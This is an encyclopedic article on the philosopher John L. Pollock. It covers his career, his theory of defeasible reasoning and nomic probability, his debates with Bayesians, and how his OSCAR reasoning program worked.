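# John L. Pollock: Philosopher, Arizona Professor and Architect of OSCAR

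## Who was John Pollock, and what course did Pollock's career take?

John Leslie Pollock (28 January 1940 – 29 September 2009) was an American philosopher who worked mainly in epistemology, the theory of knowledge and justified belief. He taught at the University of Arizona from 1978. In 1985 he began building OSCAR, a computer program meant to form beliefs and make decisions as a rational person does.

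Philosophers remember Pollock chiefly for a theory of how people can reason well from evidence that falls short of proof. He also turned that theory into exact rules that a machine could follow and wrote the program, work for which computer scientists remember him. Prakken and Horty, in *An appreciation of John Pollock’s work on the computational study of argument*, call him "one of the founding fathers" of their field, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs reach conclusions by comparing the arguments for and against them.

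The theory is about defeasible reasoning. A defeasible reason supports a conclusion without guaranteeing it, so new information can defeat it. If a vase looks red, that is a good reason to believe it is red. But anyone who then notices a red lamp shining on the vase should stop relying on its appearance, even though the vase may still be red. Pollock thought that all interesting reasoning outside mathematics includes steps of this kind, and in most of his work, both in philosophy and in programming, he tried to specify exactly how such reasoning should work.

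### Education and posts

Pollock came from Atchison, Kansas, and graduated in 1958 from the high school in St. Louis Park, a Minneapolis suburb, according to a local-history page there, *John L. Pollock*. He majored in physics, mathematics and philosophy at the University of Minnesota, finishing in 1961, and took his doctorate in philosophy at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1965. An appendix to his dissertation, *Analyticity and Implication*, contains his first writing on defeasible reasoning.

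Pollock's adviser was Ernest Adams, a logician who had started out in electrical engineering. According to Charles Chihara and Branden Fitelson's memorial notice *Ernest W. Adams* (University of California, 2009), Adams and the logician Alfred Tarski founded Berkeley's interdisciplinary Group in Logic and Methodology of Science in 1958, and Adams was best known for work on conditional ("if … then") statements and their relation to probability. Adams may have influenced Pollock's later books on conditionals and on probability. In the interview *Epistemology*, though, Pollock said that his early views on defeasible reasoning owed more to Ludwig Wittgenstein than to anyone else.

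Between 1965 and 1978 Pollock taught at the State University of New York at Buffalo, then at Rochester, and finally at the University of Michigan. His first paper on epistemology appeared in *The Philosophical Review* in 1967. By the time he moved to Tucson he had published three books, none of them about computers: a logic textbook, a treatise on knowledge and a study of conditionals.

He stayed at Arizona for the remaining 31 years of his life and helped found the university's program in cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by psychologists, linguists, philosophers and computer scientists. On his university home page for the 2001–02 academic year, he also described himself as associated with Arizona's program in artificial intelligence. The AI program was a loose federation of researchers in nine departments, including computer science, linguistics, library science and philosophy,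 and most of the departments offered courses. That year Pollock taught introductory symbolic logic in the fall, and in the spring he taught a general introduction to AI organised around constructing a rational agent.

Despite his work on OSCAR, the titles Pollock used were in philosophy and cognitive science, not computer science. On his home page, he was "Professor of Philosophy and Cognitive Science", with an office address in the philosophy department. By the later interview, he was Regents' Professor of Philosophy and Research Professor of Cognitive Science.

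The Regents title is the highest honour that Arizona's state universities give to faculty. The state system created it in 1987, according to a Tucson newspaper report, *Tabashnik, Clancy-Smith named regents' professors*. According to Prevenas (2022), *ABOR votes to confirm 5 new UArizona Regents Professors*, the university may give it to no more than 3% of its tenured and tenure-track faculty. Pollock did not use the title on his 2001–02 home page, which suggests that he was appointed later, provided he kept the page up to date.

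### The main books

Pollock published more than 100 essays and 13 books, counting a revised edition and a volume of other people's essays that he co-edited. The books' dates vary by a year or so between lists, and the surviving online copy of Pollock's own list, *Publications* (2013), sometimes differs from the publishers' dates. Where dates conflict, those below come from publishers and library catalogues.

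- *An Introduction to Symbolic Logic* (Holt, Rinehart and Winston, 1969 or 1970) is a textbook.
- *Knowledge and Justification* (Princeton, January 1975, with a 1974 copyright) argues that philosophers should explain a concept by saying what justifies people in applying it, and give up looking for conditions that define it.
- *Subjunctive Reasoning* (Reidel, 1976) is about claims of the form "if this had happened, that would have happened".
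- *Language and Thought* (Princeton, 1982) takes up the relation between what people say and what they think.
- *The Foundations of Philosophical Semantics* (Princeton, 1984) deals with the basic notions behind theories of meaning.
- *Contemporary Theories of Knowledge* (Rowman and Littlefield, 1986) treats the rules of justified belief as part of people's practical know-how, like the grammar of a language they speak.
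- *How to Build a Person* (MIT Press, 1989) introduces OSCAR to a wide readership and predicts that its descendants will literally be persons.
- *Nomic Probability and the Foundations of Induction* (Oxford, 1990) builds a theory of objective probability and derives rules for generalising from samples.
- *Technical Methods in Philosophy* (Westview, 1990) teaches philosophers the formal tools of the trade.
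- *Philosophy and AI* (MIT Press, 1991) is the collection of essays, which Pollock edited with the philosopher Robert Cummins.
- *Cognitive Carpentry* (MIT Press, 1995) sets out the theory underlying OSCAR in full.
- *Contemporary Theories of Knowledge*, second edition (Rowman and Littlefield, 1999), is a revision with Joseph Cruz.
- *Thinking about Acting* (Oxford, 2006) asks how agents with limited time, memory and computing power should make decisions.

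Pollock's titles show that he turned to AI in mid-career. He was 49 when *How to Build a Person* appeared. He kept writing about his older interests, probability and the theory of knowledge, in his later books. At some point he also wrote a second introductory logic text, which he gave away in electronic form, asking teachers and readers to send comments.

### Co-authors and the OSCAR seminar

Pollock wrote most of his books and papers alone. Besides the revised textbook with Cruz and the collection with Cummins, he and Anthony Gillies wrote "Belief Revision and Epistemology" (2000), on how a reasoner should change its beliefs when it gets new information. With Iris Oved he wrote "Vision, Knowledge, and the Mystery Link" (2005), about how seeing something can justify a belief about it. He also wrote a paper on the self with the philosopher Jenann Ismael, which appeared in a 2004 volume in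 honour of Alvin Plantinga.

The largest collaboration was "An Objectivist Argument for Thirdism", a short paper for the journal *Analysis* that carries the names of 15 members of what Pollock called the OSCAR seminar. They included Ismael, Paul Thorn, Don Fallis and Nathan Ballantyne, as well as at least one senior colleague, Terry Horgan, who was a professor in the same department.

The paper is about the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice, and in between they give her a drug that makes her forget the first waking. When Beauty wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" answer one half, since the coin is fair and she has apparently learned nothing new. "Thirders" answer one third, because over many repetitions about a third of the wakings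 follow heads. Out of 100 tosses, for example, about 50 land heads and produce 50 wakings, while the other 50 land tails and produce 100.

The seminar sided with the thirders. "Objectivist" in the title refers to objective probabilities, which measure something about the world rather than anyone's confidence. Pollock had defended such probabilities for decades against the more popular view that probabilities are degrees of belief, so the seminar was applying his theory to a problem other philosophers were already debating.

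### How Pollock worked

The National Science Foundation supported OSCAR for a number of years. Most AI researchers have teams of graduate students to do their coding, as Prakken and Horty remark, but Pollock mostly wrote his own code, in the programming language Common Lisp. They find this remarkable in a philosopher, and just as remarkable that he always implemented his theories of defeasible reasoning.

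Pollock began work on a theory as other philosophers do, by thinking up cases, judging which conclusions would be reasonable in them, and looking for general rules that fit the judgments. Then he wrote the rules as a program and ran it on cases too complicated to work through by hand. After about 25 years of this, he reported that a theory from the armchair was never precise enough to program, because it had large holes that nobody had noticed, and that once he had filled the holes, the program never did what he expected. Some of the trouble was ordinary programming error. Once he had fixed that, the remaining errors were in the theory, so he revised it.

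Pollock often changed his theory of reasoning. He had the most trouble with the rule for deciding which conclusions to accept when arguments conflict. He published one version in 1986 and 1987, found by running OSCAR that it mishandled arguments that undermine their own steps, and replaced it in 1994 and 1995. By 2002 he had another proposal, but he said in the interview that he was still modifying it and had not yet put it into the program. OSCAR could therefore lag behind Pollock's views, so a description of the program may not match what he believed at the time.

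Some readers have complained that Pollock's formal systems are too complex. Prakken and Horty think this is not entirely fair, because Pollock wanted to capture defeasible reasoning in all its complexity and refused to simplify it for the sake of neat theorems. They also point out that he was unusually explicit about his reasons for and against each design choice. This makes his changes of mind fairly easy to follow from paper to paper.

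Pollock also let visitors to the home page download the current version of OSCAR and a manual that explained its construction. He later posted the Lisp code for calculations in his papers on probability next to the papers.

People who knew Pollock in Tucson describe the same drive outside the office. In *Goodbye, John* (2009), the sociologist Kieran Healy, a friend and riding companion, remembered a "hard-charging mountain biker" who routinely left him behind on desert trails despite being almost twice his age. Jorge Ochoa-Lions, a student of Pollock's in the early 1980s who read the tribute, added that the sport then was rock climbing, and that Pollock recommended it to anyone who wanted to be among the logicians. Ochoa-Lions remembered Pollock as far more intense about mathematical logic than about climbing or cycling.

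### Death and archive

Pollock died on 29 September 2009 after a long illness, with work still in progress. A last paper on defeasible reasoning came out the following year, in the first volume of the journal *Argument & Computation*. In it he again rejected his theory of 1994 and 1995 and offered an alternative.

A memorial website now holds his papers, teaching materials and unfinished work, along with the OSCAR software. Readers can download five of his out-of-print books there for free, including *Knowledge and Justification* and *Subjunctive Reasoning*. Pollock left many of his writings in several copies, not all of them identical, and in 2013 the site's maintainers offered to search for particular versions on request.

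## How did the theory of knowledge lead Pollock to artificial intelligence?

As a high school student, Pollock rediscovered a problem that the philosopher David Hume had raised in the eighteenth century. Biologists have examined many mammals, found all of them warm-blooded, and concluded that every mammal is. The problem is to explain what justifies this conclusion, since the evidence does not logically guarantee it. In the 2008 interview, Pollock recalled being horrified that nobody could know anything. After a couple of weeks he calmed down and decided that something must be wrong with the reasoning. A good reason need not be deductive, and it can support a conclusion that might still turn out false.

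He wrote this up in the appendix to his 1965 dissertation, when, as he remembered it, nearly all philosophers thought that good reasoning had to be deductive. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock traces the word "defeasible" to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who used it in the late 1940s. Prakken and Horty explain that Hart meant that special conditions can defeat a contract that would otherwise bind the parties. Roderick Chisholm brought the term into the theory of knowledge in 1957, and Stephen Toulmin and Nicholas Rescher also worked on this kind of reasoning.

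Pollock traced Wittgenstein's influence on him to the remarks on "criteria" in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). On a common reading, a criterion is evidence that is part of a concept's meaning but falls short of proof, as groaning is evidence of pain. Pollock used the term in the title of his 1967 paper, "Criteria and our Knowledge of the Material World".

### Two ways to defeat an inference

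Most of these philosophers used defeasible reasoning but paid little attention to its logic. Pollock examined it more closely, and by 1970 he had distinguished two ways new information can defeat an inference.

If a reliable friend who has handled the vase that looks red tells the observer that it is white, the friend's word is a reason to deny that the vase is red. Pollock called such a reason a rebutting defeater. The red lamp is an undercutting defeater, a reason to think that, in the circumstances, the premises do not support the conclusion. It gives the observer no reason to think that the vase is any colour other than red.

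In both cases the observer can still believe that the vase looks red. With a deductive argument, however, nobody can rationally give up the conclusion without also giving up a premise.

Rebutting defeat works in both directions, since the vase's appearance counts against the friend's testimony just as the testimony counts against the appearance. Undercutting defeat works in only one direction, because the vase's appearance is no reason to doubt that the lamp is on.

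The distinction has spread beyond perception. In 1975 the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, citing Pollock, introduced the closely related idea of an exclusionary reason, which is a reason for not acting on certain other reasons. According to Prakken and Horty, Scott Fahlman independently introduced something like undercutting to AI in 1979, in his work on networks for storing knowledge. Later researchers dropped it from their formal treatments to keep the theory simple, and Pollock's insistence brought it back.

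### Direct realism

Pollock first applied defeasible reasoning to perception. In the 1967 paper and then in *Knowledge and Justification*, he argued that "x looks red to me" is a defeasible reason for believing "x is red", and that this reason does not rest on anything more basic. The connection does not follow from a definition of "red". People could not have learned it from experience either, since they would already have had to trust their eyes to collect the data.

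He came to call this position direct realism. On this view, a belief is defeasibly justified if someone holds it because that is how things perceptually appear, provided it is the kind of thing perception can reveal directly.

Pollock's argument is directed against an assumption most earlier theories shared, that whether a belief is justified depends only on what else the person believes. If that were so, a perceptual belief would have to either rest on other beliefs or justify itself. Older theories took the first beliefs in perception to be about appearances. Pollock replied that people rarely have such beliefs. Someone who looks at the dinner table and sees the cat licking the plates believes just that, and forms no opinion about a fuzzy brown blob above an oval surface. The belief about the cat does not justify itself either, because a person could hold the same belief for bad reasons,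 and then it would be unjustified. Pollock concluded that the visual experience, which is not a belief, must justify it, and that the shared assumption is therefore false.

The argument relies heavily on the psychological claim that people seldom form beliefs about appearances. A defender of the older view could answer that people form such beliefs without noticing, but would need evidence.

Pollock knew of earlier direct realists, notably Peter John Olivi in the thirteenth century and Thomas Reid in the eighteenth, but thought his contemporaries had largely ignored the view until he revived it. He and Iris Oved revised the view in their 2005 paper, arguing from empirical data that colours do not look the same to all people at all times. This is a problem for any simple rule that leads from a characteristic "red look" to the belief that something is red, and they proposed what Pollock called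 "a sophisticated version of direct realism".

Perception also depends on assuming that things are stable over time. Suppose a person standing between two clock towers reads 2:45 on one, turns round, reads 2:45 on the other, and reports that the clocks agree. The person is assuming that the first clock did not jump in the meantime. Pollock argued that nobody could learn from experience alone that things tend to stay as they are. To check whether a chair keeps its shape, an observer has to recognise it later as the same chair, and does so partly by its shape. So reasoning has to include some defeasible presumption of stability from the start.

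### Procedural epistemology and the analogy with grammar

Pollock thought philosophers had been using the word "justification" for at least two ideas. One is whatever turns a true belief into knowledge. He was interested in the other, which concerns how people direct their own thinking. He called the study of how a rational thinker should form beliefs "procedural epistemology."

Pollock took grammar as his model for the theory of knowledge. Fluent speakers can tell that a sentence is wrong without being able to state the rule it breaks. Linguists call this underlying ability competence and distinguish it from performance, which is what people actually say, including their slips. Pollock thought that people have a similar competence in reasoning, and that epistemologists should try to describe it.

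Pollock illustrated the difference with a version of the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task. Four cards show a red face, a black face, a nine and a ten, and subjects must choose which to turn over to find out whether every card with a red face has an even number on the other side. Most people choose the red face and the ten. The right answer is the red face and the nine, because a red face behind the nine would break the rule and nothing behind the ten could. People readily see this once it is explained. An account of performance would include the mistake, while an account of competence would give the answer people accept on reflection. Pollock therefore doubted that experimenters could discover the rules of good reasoning just by recording how subjects handle such puzzles.

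Pollock held that people have no direct access to the rules, only to judgments about particular cases. The philosopher therefore has to work like a scientist, looking for general rules that explain those judgments.

But if the rules only describe how human minds work, why should anyone obey them? Pollock's late answer was that people who notice they have broken a rule feel moved to correct themselves, and that this too is a fact about how human thinking works. This explains why people treat the rules as binding, but it does not show that the rules are good, since creatures with worse rules might feel the same urge to correct themselves.

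Pollock's interest in procedure also explains his impatience with the Gettier problem, which occupied many epistemologists after Edmund Gettier published a short paper in 1963. Philosophers had often defined knowledge as justified true belief. But if someone reads the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right, the belief is true and the person has a good reason for it, yet few would call it knowledge. Pollock granted that the puzzle was interesting, but complained that it had drawn effort away from harder questions about how perception, induction and knowledge of other minds work. He doubted that solving it would do much to answer them.

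### The dispute with the Bayesians

Bayesian epistemologists propose the laws of probability as the rules of rational thought. On their view, a rational person believes things to degrees between 0 and 1, and the degrees obey those laws.

Pollock objected that justification does not behave like a probability. Under the usual laws of probability, every necessary truth has probability 1, including every theorem of mathematics. But nobody is justified in believing a difficult theorem without some argument for it, and an argument cannot raise a probability that is already 1. Prakken and Horty repeat his example of Fermat's last theorem. If justification were a probability, mathematicians would have been as justified in believing the theorem before Andrew Wiles proved it as they were afterwards.

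Bayesians sometimes reply that their theory is about ideal agents with unlimited memory and reasoning power. Pollock answered that he wanted to know how he himself should decide what to believe. People often say, for example, that an ideal agent should believe everything that follows logically from its beliefs. No real person can do this, so it is not what a real person should do.

Fitelson (2010), in *Pollock on probability in epistemology*, offers the Bayesians a better defence. He points out that the standard laws require probability 1 only for simple tautologies, such as "it is raining or it is not raining". Following Daniel Garber's 1983 idea, a Bayesian can treat "A entails B" as a separate claim and give it a probability below 1 for someone who has not yet seen the proof. Fermat's theorem is then no longer a counterexample. Fitelson concedes that part of the objection survives, because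 some tautologies are so long that people are not justified in believing them.

They also disagreed about deduction. People routinely draw conclusions from several premises without recalculating how likely the result is. Pollock argued that if justification were a probability, this would be unsafe, since the conclusion can be less probable than any of the premises. Fitelson answers with a result from the logic of Ernest Adams, Pollock's doctoral adviser. The uncertainty of a valid conclusion is never more than the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. If two premises each have a probability of at least .95, the conclusion has a probability of at least .9, so short arguments are fairly safe. But with twenty such premises the guaranteed minimum falls to zero, so Pollock's worry remains for long chains of reasoning.

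Pollock also had a practical objection. To have a probability for every combination of just 300 simple claims, a person would need about 2<sup>300</sup> numbers, or roughly 10<sup>90</sup>. Pollock (2007) notes in *Probable Probabilities* that this is more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe. He acknowledged that Bayesian networks, a compact way of storing probabilities, need far fewer numbers when most of the claims are independent. But he also constructed a problem that is easy for people but in which Bayesian networks do not help.

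### Nomic probability

Pollock still thought that most general knowledge is about probabilities, so he needed an account of probability that did not treat it as degree of belief. His answer was nomic probability, from the Greek word for law. The nomic probability that a G is an F is, roughly, the proportion of physically possible Gs that would be Fs. Counting possible cases as well as actual ones lets him say that a coin is fair even if someone flips it once and then destroys it.

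These probabilities concern kinds of things, not individuals. To draw conclusions about individuals from them, Pollock used a rule he called the statistical syllogism. If c is a G, and the probability of a G being an F is at least r, where r is more than .5, then there is a defeasible reason to believe that c is an F. The higher r is, the stronger the reason. Someone who believes an ordinary newspaper report relies on this rule, since most reports of that kind in that kind of paper are true. More specific information can undercut the inference if it puts c in a narrower group where Fs are less common.

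Critics had long complained that nobody could define objective probability in simpler terms. Pollock replied that nobody could define "red" or "person" either, and that the way to clarify a concept is to say exactly how to reason with it. Fitelson still doubts that there are proportions among possible cases, or that people could find out what they are.

He also has a counterexample to the statistical syllogism. A man of 35 tests positive for a disease that affects one man in 10,000 of that age. The test is wrong once in 1,000 times, whether or not the man has the disease. Because the disease is so rare, about nine out of ten men who test positive do not have it, so by Pollock's rule the positive result is a strong reason to believe that the man is healthy. That sounds wrong, because the result has lowered the probability that he is healthy from .9999 to about .9. Pollock could answer in part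 that the man's belonging to a narrower group, men who test positive, undercuts the stronger inference from his age alone and leaves only a weaker one. But his rule would still count the positive result as a reason to believe that the man is healthy.

### The Y-function

Nomic probabilities are often hard to apply because a person knows too much. Suppose that 60% of people with Boris's symptoms have a certain disease. Among those who also test positive on one test the figure is 70%, and on a second test it is 75%. Boris tests positive on both. The laws of probability alone are compatible with any answer from 0 to 1. Late in his career Pollock proposed a formula for a reasonable estimate:

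Y(r, s : a) = rs(1 − a) / [a(1 − r − s) + rs]

Here r and s are the probabilities given each test alone, and a is the base rate, the probability before either test. For Boris, the top line is .7 × .75 × .4 = .21, and the bottom line is .6 × (1 − .7 − .75) + .7 × .75 = .255. The result is about .82, higher than either test gives alone, as one would expect.

In the interview Pollock gives the answer as .875, and he repeats the figure in *Probable Probabilities*. That is the value for a base rate of .5, not .6. He makes a larger slip of the same kind in *Joint Probabilities*, where he gives .25 as the answer to an example with ten sensors and a base rate of .15. This is again the value for a base rate of .5, and with .15 his formula gives more than .999. The slips don't affect the formula, but they are awkward because Pollock faulted a rival method, Dempster–Shafer theory, for in effect fixing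 the base rate at .5. His example against it is correct. If a disease has a base rate of .1 and each of two positive tests alone raises the probability to .4, then both together raise it to .8. With a base rate of .5, the formula would give about .3, so a second positive test would make the disease less likely.

Pollock justified the formula by counting possibilities. In a set of ten million things, 99% of the subsets have five million members, to within .08%. He proved similarly that nearly all the ways of choosing large sets with the proportions r, s and a give a combined proportion very close to Y, and that exceptions become vanishingly rare as the sets grow. The statistical syllogism then makes it reasonable to expect a combined proportion close to Y.

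This last step is less secure than the mathematics. The statistical syllogism works only for "projectible" properties, which excludes artificial ones. Pollock admitted that nobody had a good analysis of projectibility, and he assumed that his probabilities met the condition.

Pollock tested the formula on 13 people, who had five seconds to scan each of 100 lists of words for "box" and "cat". When neither of two subjects found a word, he compared how often it was really absent with the formula's prediction. The ratio of the two averaged 0.995 over 78 pairs of subjects. This was one small test, and it used a kind of case that suits the formula. Pollock warned against using the formula where two things both cause a result, as poisoning and shooting both cause death, or where some events are easier for every sensor to detect.

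### From the armchair to the program

Pollock obtained many of these results with software. When commercial algebra programs failed on his equations or ran out of memory, he wrote one in Lisp that did better. By then he had been testing philosophical theories on computers for two decades.

Pollock wanted epistemology to provide a theory of how to reason well. Such a theory is also part of a design for a rational thinker, and building such a thinker was the traditional aim of AI. The rules of reasoning have to work in cases of any complexity, but Pollock observed that a philosopher in an armchair can invent and judge only fairly simple ones. In a complicated case, philosophers may even believe that their own theory gives the sensible answer when it gives an absurd one. Pollock concluded that a machine should produce the test cases and apply the rules to them, and in 1985 he began OSCAR.

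The gaps and errors he then found in his own theories supported this suspicion. But a program can show only what a theory implies. Someone still has to judge whether the result is reasonable, and that judgment may be unreliable in complicated cases. Pollock accepted that intuitions about particular cases would probably always be the starting point, and advised philosophers to rely only on very clear ones.

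Pollock already had one piece of theory precise enough for a machine, the first version of his rule for deciding which conclusions to accept when arguments conflict. He called the rule a semantics for defeasible reasoning. He dated this first version to 1978 in the interview and to 1979 in *Defeasible Reasoning*. He left it unpublished because he knew nothing of AI and doubted that philosophers would be interested.

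Around 1980 several AI researchers, including John McCarthy and Raymond Reiter, independently arrived at defeasible reasoning, which they called "nonmonotonic logic". They were trying to solve the frame problem, which is roughly how a program can work out what stays the same when something changes, without checking every fact. Pollock did not publish his semantics until 1986 and 1987. Prakken and Horty judge that if he had published it at once, it would have been the first argument-based theory of defeasible reasoning and one of the first nonmonotonic systems of any kind.

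Pollock credited AI researchers with examining the details of defeasible reasoning more closely than philosophers had. But he thought their theories were "epistemologically naïve", because they could not accommodate the kinds of defeasible reasoning that people actually use.

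## How did OSCAR work, and what did it achieve?

OSCAR is a Lisp program of about two megabytes. Its base is a theorem prover for first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not". The prover uses natural deduction, the step-by-step style of proof that students learn in introductory courses. Pollock built on this prover to make a defeasible reasoner, which also works out which conclusions to keep when arguments conflict.

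OSCAR's rules of inference sit in a separate file, and users can write new ones in a small special-purpose language without being experts in Lisp. They can also replace the procedure for settling conflicts by redefining a single function, as Pollock explains in *OSCAR*, a long description of the program.

### From input to conclusion

The program takes information and questions as input. The information may be ordinary premises or "percepts", which record how something looks, when, and how clearly. In a complete agent, the questions would come from the part that makes plans.

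OSCAR puts conclusions and questions into a queue and repeatedly takes the item with the highest priority. If the item is a conclusion, the program looks for rules that lead forward from it. If it is a question, the program looks for rules that could answer it and adds their premises to the queue as further questions. The two searches meet when a conclusion matches a question.

The questions keep the search under control. The program immediately infers P and Q separately from "P and Q", but it joins two conclusions into "P and Q" only if a question requires it. Otherwise it would join every conclusion to every other, then join the results, and never reach a useful conclusion.

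Every step adds a conclusion to the inference graph, with links to whatever supports it and whatever it defeats. The program then computes which conclusions are undefeated, and those are its beliefs for the time being.

This two-way search made OSCAR fast even at ordinary deduction. Geoff Sutcliffe, a founder of a public library of problems for theorem provers, challenged Pollock to run it against Otter, a highly respected prover. OSCAR was on average 40 times faster, even though it was written in Lisp and Otter in C, a faster language. Pollock's reports of the contest differ. In *OSCAR*, he reports 212 problems, including 16 that only OSCAR solved and three that only Otter solved. *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR*, an earlier paper, reports 163 problems, of which Otter missed 16 and OSCAR three. A few extreme cases can heavily affect an average ratio, so the number of problems solved is probably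 better evidence.

### The million-ticket lottery

The lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg published in 1961, is a good test of any defeasible reasoner. In the paradox, a fair lottery has a million tickets, and exactly one will win. Ticket 1 is almost certain to lose, so the statistical syllogism gives a strong reason to believe that it will. The same reasoning applies to every other ticket. But if every ticket loses, that contradicts the fact that one will win.

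OSCAR's inference graph contains an argument against each of these conclusions. For example, one argument is that tickets 2 to 1,000,000 will lose and one ticket must win, so ticket 1 will win. This rebuts the conclusion that ticket 1 will lose. Since all the reasons are equally strong, none prevails, which Pollock called collective defeat. The program accepts none of the million conclusions, though it can still accept that each ticket is very unlikely to win.

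The counterarguments count as strong because Pollock assumed, in the version of 1994 and 1995, that an argument is as strong as its weakest step, however many steps it has. Each step here is nearly certain, but by the laws of probability the chance that tickets 2 to 1,000,000 all lose is only one in a million.

### Arguments that defeat themselves

Pollock's 1987 rule assesses arguments in rounds. In round zero, every argument counts unless one of its own steps defeats another. In each later round, an argument counts if no argument that counted in the previous round defeats it. The reasoner accepts an argument if it counts in every round from some point on.

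Suppose Jones comes into a windowless room and says that it is raining, and Smith then comes in and says that it is not. Both arguments count in round zero, neither counts in round one, both count in round two, and this alternation never ends, so the people in the room should accept neither. If they learn that Smith has not been outside, this undercuts the argument from Smith's word, which no longer counts after round zero. The argument from Jones's word then counts again from round two onward.

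The trouble came from arguments that defeat themselves. Prakken and Horty give the example of a witness, John, who says that he is not credible. If his statement is a reason to believe that he is not credible, then his saying something is no reason to believe it, and that includes this statement. The 1987 rule discards the whole argument at the start because it undermines its own first step. But the shorter argument, that John says he is not credible and therefore is not, contains no such conflict, and the only argument that could have defeated it has been discarded. So the reasoner accepts that John is not credible. If John also says that the suspect hit the victim, the reasoner accepts that too.

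Pollock found another case, which he called "the lottery paradox paradox". Suppose someone knows about the lottery only from a newspaper. The report supports the belief that one ticket will win. It also supports the belief that each ticket will lose, and together these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, so the report must be wrong. Taken alone, this looks like another argument that defeats itself. It seems to follow that nobody should believe the newspaper, which is absurd, since newspapers routinely report lotteries accurately.

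The rule of 1994 and 1995, the one in *Cognitive Carpentry*, does away with rounds. It considers every way of marking the conclusions "undefeated" or "defeated" that satisfies these conditions:

- Given information is undefeated.
- Any other conclusion is undefeated if everything it rests on is undefeated and everything that would defeat it is defeated.
- A conclusion is defeated if something it rests on is defeated, or if something undefeated defeats it.

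Each way must mark as many conclusions as it consistently can. The reasoner accepts only arguments that come out undefeated every time.

There are a million ways to mark the lottery conclusions, and each rejects "this ticket will lose" for one ticket and keeps it for the other 999,999, so no ticket's conclusion survives in all of them. Because one of these conclusions is always rejected, the argument that no ticket will win fails every time, and the newspaper report stands. No marking of "John is not credible" is consistent, so it stays unmarked. John's statement about the suspect also stays unmarked, because its possible defeater is never marked "defeated". The reasoner accepts neither statement.

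Pollock also required that a single argument for a conclusion survive every way of marking the graph. If one witness says the suspect was in Paris and another says Rome, both accounts imply that the suspect was not in London. Each way of marking the graph keeps one of the two arguments for this, but neither argument survives in all of them, so the reasoner does not accept the conclusion. This is reasonable if both witnesses may be wrong, though someone sure that one of them is right would want to accept it.

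The new rule also had a flaw. In standard logic a contradiction implies everything, so a reasoner must stop two conflicting arguments from combining to attack unrelated beliefs. Pollock thought that one of the two would always be defeated. According to Prakken and Horty, Martin Caminada showed in 2005 that this fails if both arguments rest on self-defeating ones. For example, two witnesses who contradict each other and each deny their own credibility could keep the reasoner from believing an unrelated weather forecast.

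### The revisions of 2002 and 2009

In the 1994–95 version, a defeater either succeeds completely or has no effect, so an argument of strength .90 is not weakened by a counterargument of strength .89. In 2002 Pollock proposed treating justification as a matter of degree, so that a weaker counterargument would reduce the justification for a conclusion without eliminating it. He believed that OSCAR was the only running system that took account of the strength of arguments, but he was not confident that it did so correctly.

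The 2009 revision dealt with circles of defeat. Suppose Albert and Bob each say the other is unreliable. Albert also says the suspect hit the victim, and Donald says the suspect did not. There are two ways to mark the graph, one in which Albert is trusted and one in which Bob is, so the reasoner believes neither Albert nor Donald about the suspect.

With Carole added, Albert says Bob is unreliable, Bob says Carole is, and Carole says Albert is. If Albert is reliable, Bob is not, so nothing discredits Carole, and Carole's statement makes Albert unreliable. No consistent marking exists for these three. Albert's statement about the suspect can therefore never be undefeated, but it can still be rejected in favour of Donald's. So the reasoner believes Donald if the circle has three members but not if it has two.

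Pollock thought this difference between odd and even circles made no sense. Trevor Bench-Capon, a researcher in AI and law, disagreed, arguing that odd circles are paradoxes while even ones are dilemmas. If Bench-Capon was right, the 2009 revision was unnecessary.

### The match with Dung's theory

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published a theory of arguments based only on which ones attack which, not on their content. Most researchers in the field now use it. It turned out to include both of Pollock's earlier rules.

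Dung's "grounded" semantics starts by accepting the arguments that nothing attacks. It then adds any argument whose attackers are all defeated by arguments already accepted, and repeats this step until there is nothing to add. Dung proved that Pollock's 1987 rule gives the same result, provided no argument defeats itself.

Under the "preferred" semantics, the arguments in a set must not attack one another and must together answer every attack on a member. A set that meets these conditions is preferred if no larger set containing it also meets them. For Jones and Smith there are two preferred sets, one with each man's argument, while the grounded set is empty. Prakken and Horty credit Hadassa Jakobovits with proving that the ways of marking a graph under Pollock's 1994–95 rule match the preferred sets. Pollock credited a 2005 paper by Quoc Bao Vo and two colleagues instead, and he also described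 the match for his earlier rule differently from Prakken and Horty.

In *Historical Overview of Formal Argumentation*, Prakken calls Pollock the father of argumentation in AI and Dung its midwife, though he admits to some exaggeration. Pollock contributed the concept of a defeasible reason. Dung made the subject respectable in mainstream AI by showing that a very simple theory could cover Pollock's system and several of its rivals.

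### Acting before the reasoning is finished

All these rules determine what to accept given a complete set of arguments. In first-order logic, however, the search for arguments may never end. No procedure can always tell whether an argument for a given conclusion exists, so none can always tell whether a defeater exists. OSCAR therefore builds arguments without first ruling out defeaters, computes which conclusions are undefeated so far, and recomputes as the graph grows.

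In a shorter paper also titled *OSCAR*, Pollock (2007) calls such reasoning "doubly defeasible" because either new information or more thought about the same information can overturn a conclusion. He calls a conclusion "justified" if it survives in the current graph of arguments, and "warranted" if it would survive in a graph of every possible argument from the same input. An agent has to act on what is justified now because it cannot wait for an endless search to finish.

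In 1980, Raymond Reiter and David Israel had pointed out that, in general, a program that never retracts a conclusion cannot list all the warranted conclusions and only those. Pollock proved that, if the rules are well behaved, a program that may retract conclusions can ensure that each warranted conclusion eventually becomes justified and stays so, while each unwarranted one eventually drops out for good. He compared the process to a soap bubble that wobbles less and less as it settles into shape.

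This guarantee applies to the long run. It does not limit how long a mistake may last, and the agent cannot tell whether a particular belief has settled. Pollock accepted that an intelligent agent can therefore set problems aside but never finish with them. As far as he knew, OSCAR was the only implemented defeasible reasoner that could handle full first-order logic.

### Perception, change and causation

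Pollock gave OSCAR rules for several of the kinds of reasoning he had studied as a philosopher. If something looks red at a certain time, the program infers with strength .98 that it is red then. It also infers that things stay as they are, but with less strength as time passes. The strength is 2d<sup>t</sup> − 1, where d is the rate of decay and t is the time elapsed. If d is .99 per minute, the strength falls to about .81 after ten minutes and to zero after 69.

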